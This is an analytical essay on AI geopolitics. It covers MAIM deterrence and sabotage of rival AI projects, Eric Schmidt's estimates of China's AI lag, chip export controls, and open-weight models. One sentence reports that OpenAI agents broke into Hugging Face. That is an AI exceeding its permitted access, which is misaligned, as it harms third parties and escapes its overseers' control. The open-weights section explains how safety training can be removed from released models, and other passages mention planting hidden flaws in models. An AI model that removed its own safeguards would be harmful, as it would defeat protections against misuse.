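Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need exact red lines. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested that threshold by taking down the power grid. Delaney makes a similar point in the later IAPS review with the example of Russia, which does not know exactly which incursion into NATO airspace would get one of its aircraft shot down but is still restrained by the possibility.

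These examples are weaker than they look, because a rival may not know whether anything has happened in AI research. When a power grid fails or a jet crosses a border, everyone knows something has happened, and the only doubt is how much the victim will tolerate.

Anthropic's safety policy illustrates the difficulty. Its threshold for AI-accelerated progress applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic drew no lesson for deterrence, and faster progress is not the same as fully autonomous research. But if a company with complete access to its own data relied on a forecast, a rival government would be unlikely to find a clearer point at which to act.

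Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers. Outsiders can watch both, but a line there would also delay useful AI. His proposal resembles his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data center. An attack would then at least enforce a rule that governments had announced beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier lines once inspections are in place, which suggests that the two camps disagree more about timing than about the use of force.

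### Stopping a project or only delaying it

Deterrence can work by denial, which persuades a rival that it will fail, or by punishment, which persuades it that the consequences would outweigh the benefits of success. MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, but Abecassis doubts that sabotage can block a rival's progress enough to deter it.

Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice tampering and could restore an earlier saved version. Malicious code that destroys hardware would have to reach many kinds of machine run by different organizations, and operators could cut the power before it spread. Even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. Abecassis has also taken part in tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed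 down, but neither stopped. He admits the sample is small.

Conventional bombing would not reach every target either. Mazarr says neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr made what may be the most damaging argument, that a state loses its AI project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers the attack. If the two outcomes are about equally bad, the state might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails or never comes. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten something beyond the project, which would turn MAIM into deterrence by punishment and raise the risk of war.

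Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Having to protect its project would slow that state down. If the most severe threats apply to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, developers have a reason to choose safer ones. And a government that hardens its data centers while refusing all talks reveals its intentions to its rivals. Delaney, in the review for IAPS, adds that China could plant hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claim to have done so, which might make the US military hesitate to trust its own system.

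Delay can also help a rival more than the critics allow. In the earlier example of a tenfold speedup, the leader would lose ten months of progress at the ordinary pace for each month of lost work. A rival six months behind might need only a few successful attacks to catch up. But both projects would continue throughout this war of attrition, and deterrence was supposed to make such attacks unnecessary.

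### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem is that the victim can deter the saboteur. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader who ordered such an attack would risk nuclear war to avoid the risk of American domination, and might reasonably prefer to risk domination.

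Hendrycks and Khoja use the same American threat to show that vague lines can deter. If they are right, the threat also deters China from the most destructive cyberattacks on American data centers, but MAIM depends on China being willing to carry those out. That would leave China with quieter sabotage that would not provoke the threatened response, and the critics expect such sabotage only to slow a project down.

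The threat is also less credible because governments treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials understand the stakes, and note that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Data centers have already become targets in wartime, as when Iran bombed Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026 during its conflict with the United States. But MAIM depends on a credible threat to attack a nuclear power in peacetime, which is harder to make.

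In the review for IAPS, Delaney's personal judgment is that there is a 70 percent chance China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it did, Delaney sees a 60 percent chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The three multiply to about 25 percent. Delaney calls this the chance of a slowdown of six months or more, but by the review's own definitions such a delay needs only the first two steps, which gives 42 percent. The 25 percent is the chance that the threat also changes American policy. Even that is fairly high for someone who had argued eight months earlier that the scheme probably would not work.

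### The risk of a wider war

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, think preventive war is unlikely overall, but more likely when a state attacks to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than when it attacks to stop a rival from gaining one. This is a problem for MAIM because it suggests that the lagging state, whose threat is supposed to restrain the leader, is less likely to strike than the leader.

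Others are more worried about miscalculation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments could both expect to win a war. Schmidt and Kissinger described the same difficulty. One government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already crippled its systems. MAIM would make this more likely, since covert sabotage is one of the first steps on its escalation ladder.

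Two of the same authors nevertheless see some promise in deterrence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing is in no country's interest, and list cooperation and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures" as better alternatives. Whether deterrence works depends largely on which measures remain available. Cyberattacks can disrupt a project, and a rival can start with a small one and wait for a response. If hardened networks left missile strikes as the only effective option, the rival would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

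Hendrycks and Khoja say the critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might go to war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models, and that an agreed ladder of lesser steps gives it alternatives. They also reject RAND's description of sabotage threats as "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor. Even if they are right about who the aggressor is, an American president would be unlikely to accept that China had acted in self-defense if it had just attacked American data centers.

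RAND researchers have proposed protecting AI projects instead of threatening to sabotage them. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to keep roughly level in AI, and to disperse, hide and harden their facilities. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, borrowing from the measures that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. Hendrycks and his co-authors, however, regard hardening as a provocation.

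The disagreement is largely about speed. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one country total power. If he is right, countries have little reason to attack and plenty of time to build defenses. But if a recursion can turn a short lead into an overwhelming one within months, a promise not to attack would be hard to keep. The doubling METR found is faster than Mazarr's gradual picture would suggest but much slower than the paper's tenfold speedup, so it does not settle the matter.

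### Whether governments think this way

MAIM assumes that China fears both American domination and a loss of control over AI. There is new evidence for the second fear. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

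The essay makes it more plausible that Chinese leaders would see a reckless American project as a threat to China, but it does not show that they would sabotage one. Leaders with that fear could also regulate AI at home, and China's economic planning agency said the same month that it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

Evidence for the first fear is weaker. Jacob Stokes, in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues say China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If Beijing does not expect a decisive American breakthrough, it has no reason to threaten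 war over one.

No government has publicly adopted MAIM, and Mazarr sees no sign that Washington or Beijing is thinking about AI in those terms. Their armed forces may well have plans to attack each other's data centers, but a secret plan does little to deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Publicly, the two governments have moved toward talks. Their leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions.

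Think tanks have taken the idea further. In August 2026 CNAS urged Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Stokes, who served in the Obama administration, wrote that in some circumstances the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centers, even before China had AGI. In the United States, Wilkins (2026) covered the proposal in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*. The Chinese news site Guancha (2026) called it reckless to treat a technology that does not yet exist as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure.

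## Warnings about China and open-weight models

Schmidt has estimated the American lead in AI several times since 2017, and the figure has shrunk from years to months.

| Date | Schmidt's estimate |
|---|---|
| November 2017 | The lead lasts about five more years, then China is roughly level |
| May 2024 | Two or three years |
| 2025 | One to two years |
| May 2026 | Within six months |

The first entry is a prediction of when the US lead would end, and the others are estimates of its size. In the talk transcribed in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), Schmidt assumed that the United States would stay ahead for five years, until about 2022, after which "we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly." In May 2024 he told Bloomberg TV that America was still ahead by "two or three years probably", which he called an eternity in his world, according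 to Barinka, Hyde and Alba's *Eric Schmidt on buying TikTok* (2024). The 2025 figure is Schmidt's own recollection, from the May 2026 talk transcribed in Sozai's *Dr. Eric Schmidt*. He recalled saying a year earlier that China was one to two years behind, and said that the latest analysis put it within six months.

His view also moved back and forth more than the table suggests. In a Bloomberg interview about a new book (probably *Genesis*, which would date it to late 2024), he said he had been wrong to think China was two to two and a half years behind. CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* quotes him saying that new Chinese models had caught up or were "very close behind". In December 2025 he warned that China might fall behind for lack of capital, as Chang reported in *Schmidt says China's AI ascent is losing lift as capital thins*. Five months later he said the gap had almost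 closed. His estimates seem to follow the latest news, since he gave the May 2026 figure about a week after DeepSeek released its V4 model.

Independent comparisons from late 2026 are consistent with a gap of some months. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index.

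The gap had looked smaller in the summer. The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (2026) described new models from Moonshot and another Chinese company, Z.ai, as rivals to American ones. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, said that Z.ai's GLM 5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic. But such comparisons cover only public models, and the leading American companies have stronger ones they have not released. Six months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the gap between public models, but it may understate the American lead when unreleased models are included.

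### Chip controls

In May 2026 Schmidt attributed the shrinking gap mainly to Chinese engineers' ability to manage with weaker chips. As chair of the 2021 commission, he had worked with the first Trump administration and then Biden's to restrict China's access to AI hardware. He said the policy had appeared to work but was "largely beginning to not work". Chinese developers had come close to the top American models using Huawei's much less powerful Ascend chips, and had written new software to work around the chips' delays and design limits. The Chinese technology site ITHome (2026) confirmed the remarks after a video of them spread on Chinese social media in June.

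Schmidt had never expected the controls to stop China altogether. In a 2024 interview, Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, he called them "effectively a cost tax". A developer can train a large model on slower chips, but needs more of them and more time. By that standard, a Chinese model near the frontier does not prove that the policy has failed. Judging the policy would require knowing how much sooner and more cheaply Chinese companies would have got there with unrestricted access to the best chips, which nobody can observe directly.

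The hardware gap is still large. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the difference could reach 17 times by 2027. It also says that Huawei's newest chip lags one that Nvidia introduced in 2022. DeepSeek's founder has said that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips, never funding. Tim Fist, who quoted this in testimony to Congress, called export controls the main and perhaps only obstacle to Chinese parity. The founder's remark counts against Schmidt's December 2025 view that China's weakness was capital.

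On the other hand, Chinese companies are becoming less dependent on American chips, partly because Beijing wants them to. After Washington allowed Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip, Beijing opened a security investigation that amounted to an import ban, according to the South China Morning Post. Beijing also kept out the more powerful H200 after Washington approved its export. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced that it was moving to Huawei's chips. Six days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said such a move would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, found that the shortage of computing power was real but that China's AI industry was adapting to it.

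Some of what looked like Chinese ingenuity also depended on a gap in US rules, which let Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centers without importing any. Since November 19, 2026, the US has required licenses for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it completely loses access to rented chips overseas, according to unnamed sources in a Business Times report that month, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

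The rule is too new to have affected any model. But if Moonshot's forecast is right, one of China's best developers still depended heavily on American chips six months after Schmidt said the controls were beginning to fail. His remark is more defensible as a warning that the controls could no longer keep China years behind than as a claim that they no longer mattered.

### A race to use AI

During 2025 Schmidt came to think that China was aiming less at AGI than at putting AI into products and robots. In a short TIME essay that December, *How the U.S. Can Win the AI Race*, Schmidt (2025) wrote that American laboratories were spending extraordinary sums on AGI, while China expected the largest gains to come from widespread use. The Chinese government's AI+ initiative aims for 90 percent integration in key sectors by 2030, with an emphasis on manufacturing. Schmidt cited an Edelman poll in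 which 60 percent of Chinese employees said they used AI at least weekly, compared with 37 percent of American workers, though the poll did not measure how much they gained from it.

Schmidt argued that the United States should fix the energy shortages that limit its computing power. He wanted companies to make powerful models available to small and midsize businesses and to train their own workers to use AI. He also wanted government, industry and research institutions to work together to regain the lead in open-source AI, his usual term for open-weight models.

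Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* supports Schmidt's account of China's priorities, but attributes them to constraints on the industry as well as to government policy. A company that can't get enough of the best chips has good reason to focus on cheap models and practical products. If the chip shortage partly explains China's priorities, they could change once its chips improve. Chinese companies are also still pursuing the frontier, as the 2026 releases from Moonshot and Z.ai showed.

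The essay ends by warning that America could win "the AI frontier" and still lose "the AI era". This is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's six-month scenario, in which the first country to reach superintelligence gains a lead that nobody can close. In that scenario, the winner would have little to fear from a rival with better-equipped factories. If the essay is right, getting there first matters less, which weakens the case for threatening sabotage to stop a rival from doing so. Both could be true at different times, with adoption deciding the contest until an intelligence recursion begins, but Schmidt does not say so in the essay.

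### Open weights and misuse

Schmidt's older worry about open-weight models is that terrorists and hostile governments will misuse them. He told Noema in 2024 that he was "much more concerned about the proliferation of open source" than about China's access to chips. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, or parameters, anyone can copy them, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, and nobody can recall the copies. At the time, he saw open models mainly as a way for Western technology to reach China. He said nearly all the Chinese work he saw on his latest visit had started from Western open models.

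Publishing a model's weights also weakens its safeguards. Developers commonly teach a model to refuse dangerous requests through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge its answers and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also add filters, watch for abuse and close accounts. But someone with a copy can remove the filters and train the model until it stops refusing, usually for far less than the model cost to build. Schmidt wanted safeguards that "evil people" could not undo, and said in 2024 that the problem of limiting proliferation was unsolved.

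*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes barring developers from releasing the weights of models with expert-level skill in virology. Because the limit depends on what a model can do, it would not affect most open models.

### Open weights and influence

Schmidt also worries that most of the world will come to rely on Chinese AI. In late 2025 he said on a podcast that many American models were closed and expensive, while Chinese ones were often free, so countries with small budgets would choose those. Chang and Hsiao, in *Eric Schmidt warns global rise of Chinese AI models poses geopolitical risks*, reported his concern that Chinese models could become the global standard. In May 2026 he complained that China was spreading open-source technology that was "not controlled in any way by us". China Daily reported that by October he was predicting that most countries would use Chinese models.

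Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says that users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. It also says that Chinese models are becoming the usual basis for governments' own AI projects across the 150 countries in China's Belt and Road program. A Hudson Institute analysis of the open-source contest reports that Chinese open models have overtaken American ones in both monthly and total downloads. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one person may download a model many times without using it and a company may serve millions of people from a single download.

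It is less clear how much influence China would gain. In Gardels's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng argues that a model's answers reflect the values of the country that made it, for example when someone asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Ng also expects America to have less say in how the technology develops if companies build their software on Chinese models. If the most popular models run best on Huawei's chips, they could also help Huawei sell those chips.

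A government that runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own computers does not need China's permission to keep using it, and it can retrain the model to change its answers. Nobody can take back open weights once they are released, which makes them dangerous in a terrorist's hands but also limits the publisher's power over everyone else. The government still relies on China for the next version, but this gives China less control than a supplier has over customers who use its model through its own servers.

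American companies have that stronger hold, and in 2026 the White House used it to temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Ng said this had made many governments more eager to secure AI that nobody could take away from them.

### The case for open weights

This independence is one of the main arguments for open models. In an explainer on Washington's fears about Chinese open-source AI, Brookings describes the contest as one over access as well as performance. An open model is usually cheaper, and a hospital or ministry can run it without sending records to a foreign company. Many open models are small enough to run on a laptop, according to Asia Society. People can adapt them to local languages and needs, and outside researchers can study them more closely than models available only through a company's servers.

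Defenders also benefit from open-weight models. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face used a Chinese model to help work out what had happened, according to Sebastian Mallaby's *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

In January 2025, just after DeepSeek released R1, Schmidt made a strategic case for American open models in a *Washington Post* essay that called DeepSeek's rise a turning point. According to Xinhua's *Former Google CEO calls DeepSeek "turning point" for AI race* (2025), he urged the United States to do more open-source work, invest more in infrastructure, including the Stargate data-center project, and have its leading laboratories share their training methods. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published five weeks later, proposed a limit on releasing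 dangerous models.

The two positions conflict, because fear of misuse is a reason to publish fewer models and fear of Chinese influence is a reason for America to publish more. More American releases would not remove the Chinese models already in circulation, and sharing training methods would also help Chinese companies. Banning Chinese models inside the United States, an idea that divided Silicon Valley in the summer of 2026, would not prevent misuse either, because terrorists elsewhere could still download them.

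### Whether a capability threshold would help

A limit like the paper's could in principle satisfy both concerns. American companies would publish strong models that fall below the limit and keep those above it on their own servers. This would preserve most of the benefits of open weights, since few users need help with dangerous viruses. But general progress tends to improve a model's scientific ability along with its other abilities, so the best models would eventually all exceed the limit. American companies would then have to withhold theirs, and if Chinese companies did not, users who wanted the best open model would choose a Chinese one.

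One way around this is to leave dangerous material out of training, so that a model becomes more capable in general without becoming an expert in weapons. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 percent to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal canceled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the weights on November 4.

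The result is discouraging for efforts to limit hacking skill, because much of that skill probably comes from being good at programming, which customers want. Virology may be easier to separate because it depends more on specialized knowledge that ordinary users would hardly miss. Removing that knowledge might reduce the dangerous skill further while doing less harm to the model's general usefulness, but the Kimi figures are not enough to tell. Someone with the weights could also undo a biological filter by training the model on the missing material, so a developer would need to test how dangerous the model could become after release, as well as how dangerous it was at release.

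Any such limit would need Chinese participation, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Chinese developers would have to test their models against a standard close to the American one before publishing them, and withhold any that failed. Cheating would be easier to detect than under most arms agreements, since anyone can download and test a published model. But a published model cannot be recalled, so the agreement would have to rely on tests before release, which foreign governments could not easily see.

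China has reasons to refuse, since open models bring it influence and, according to Asia Society, Xi Jinping himself set out an open AI strategy. Just Security argues that Chinese open-weight models have exposed the limits of an American strategy that relies on denying China technology and markets, and the United States cannot embargo files that are already online.

There are also signs that Chinese companies will not publish everything. Moonshot chose to remove the cyberattack material, and Bloomberg reported that Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in mid-November 2026 without releasing its weights. Alibaba may simply want customers to pay for its best model. But if other leading Chinese companies also withheld their best models' weights, both of Schmidt's worries would ease without a treaty. The safety standards that China's planning agency promised that month are meant to cover an AI system's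 whole life cycle, so they could include tests before release.

### Cooperation with China

Throughout his warnings about China, Schmidt has also called for cooperation. *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025) reports that he told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that countries should set boundaries for the technology together and reach a clear consensus on key issues through discussion. In October 2026 he said that the contest was not zero-sum and that China was not America's enemy.

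In the Noema interview, Schmidt described joining informal talks with Chinese experts, which then dealt mainly with biological and cyber threats. He proposed a "no-surprise rule" under which each country would tell the other before training something completely new at the frontier of AI, much as nuclear powers track and acknowledge one another's missile launches so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

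A rule requiring governments to announce major training runs would reduce the risk of a false alarm, but it became harder to defend after Schmidt co-wrote a paper predicting that rivals would sabotage such projects. An announcement would give a rival time to prepare an attack. A shared limit on releasing models with expert virology skill would require less of both governments, because neither would have to reveal what it was building. Both would also be safer if terrorists could not download such models.
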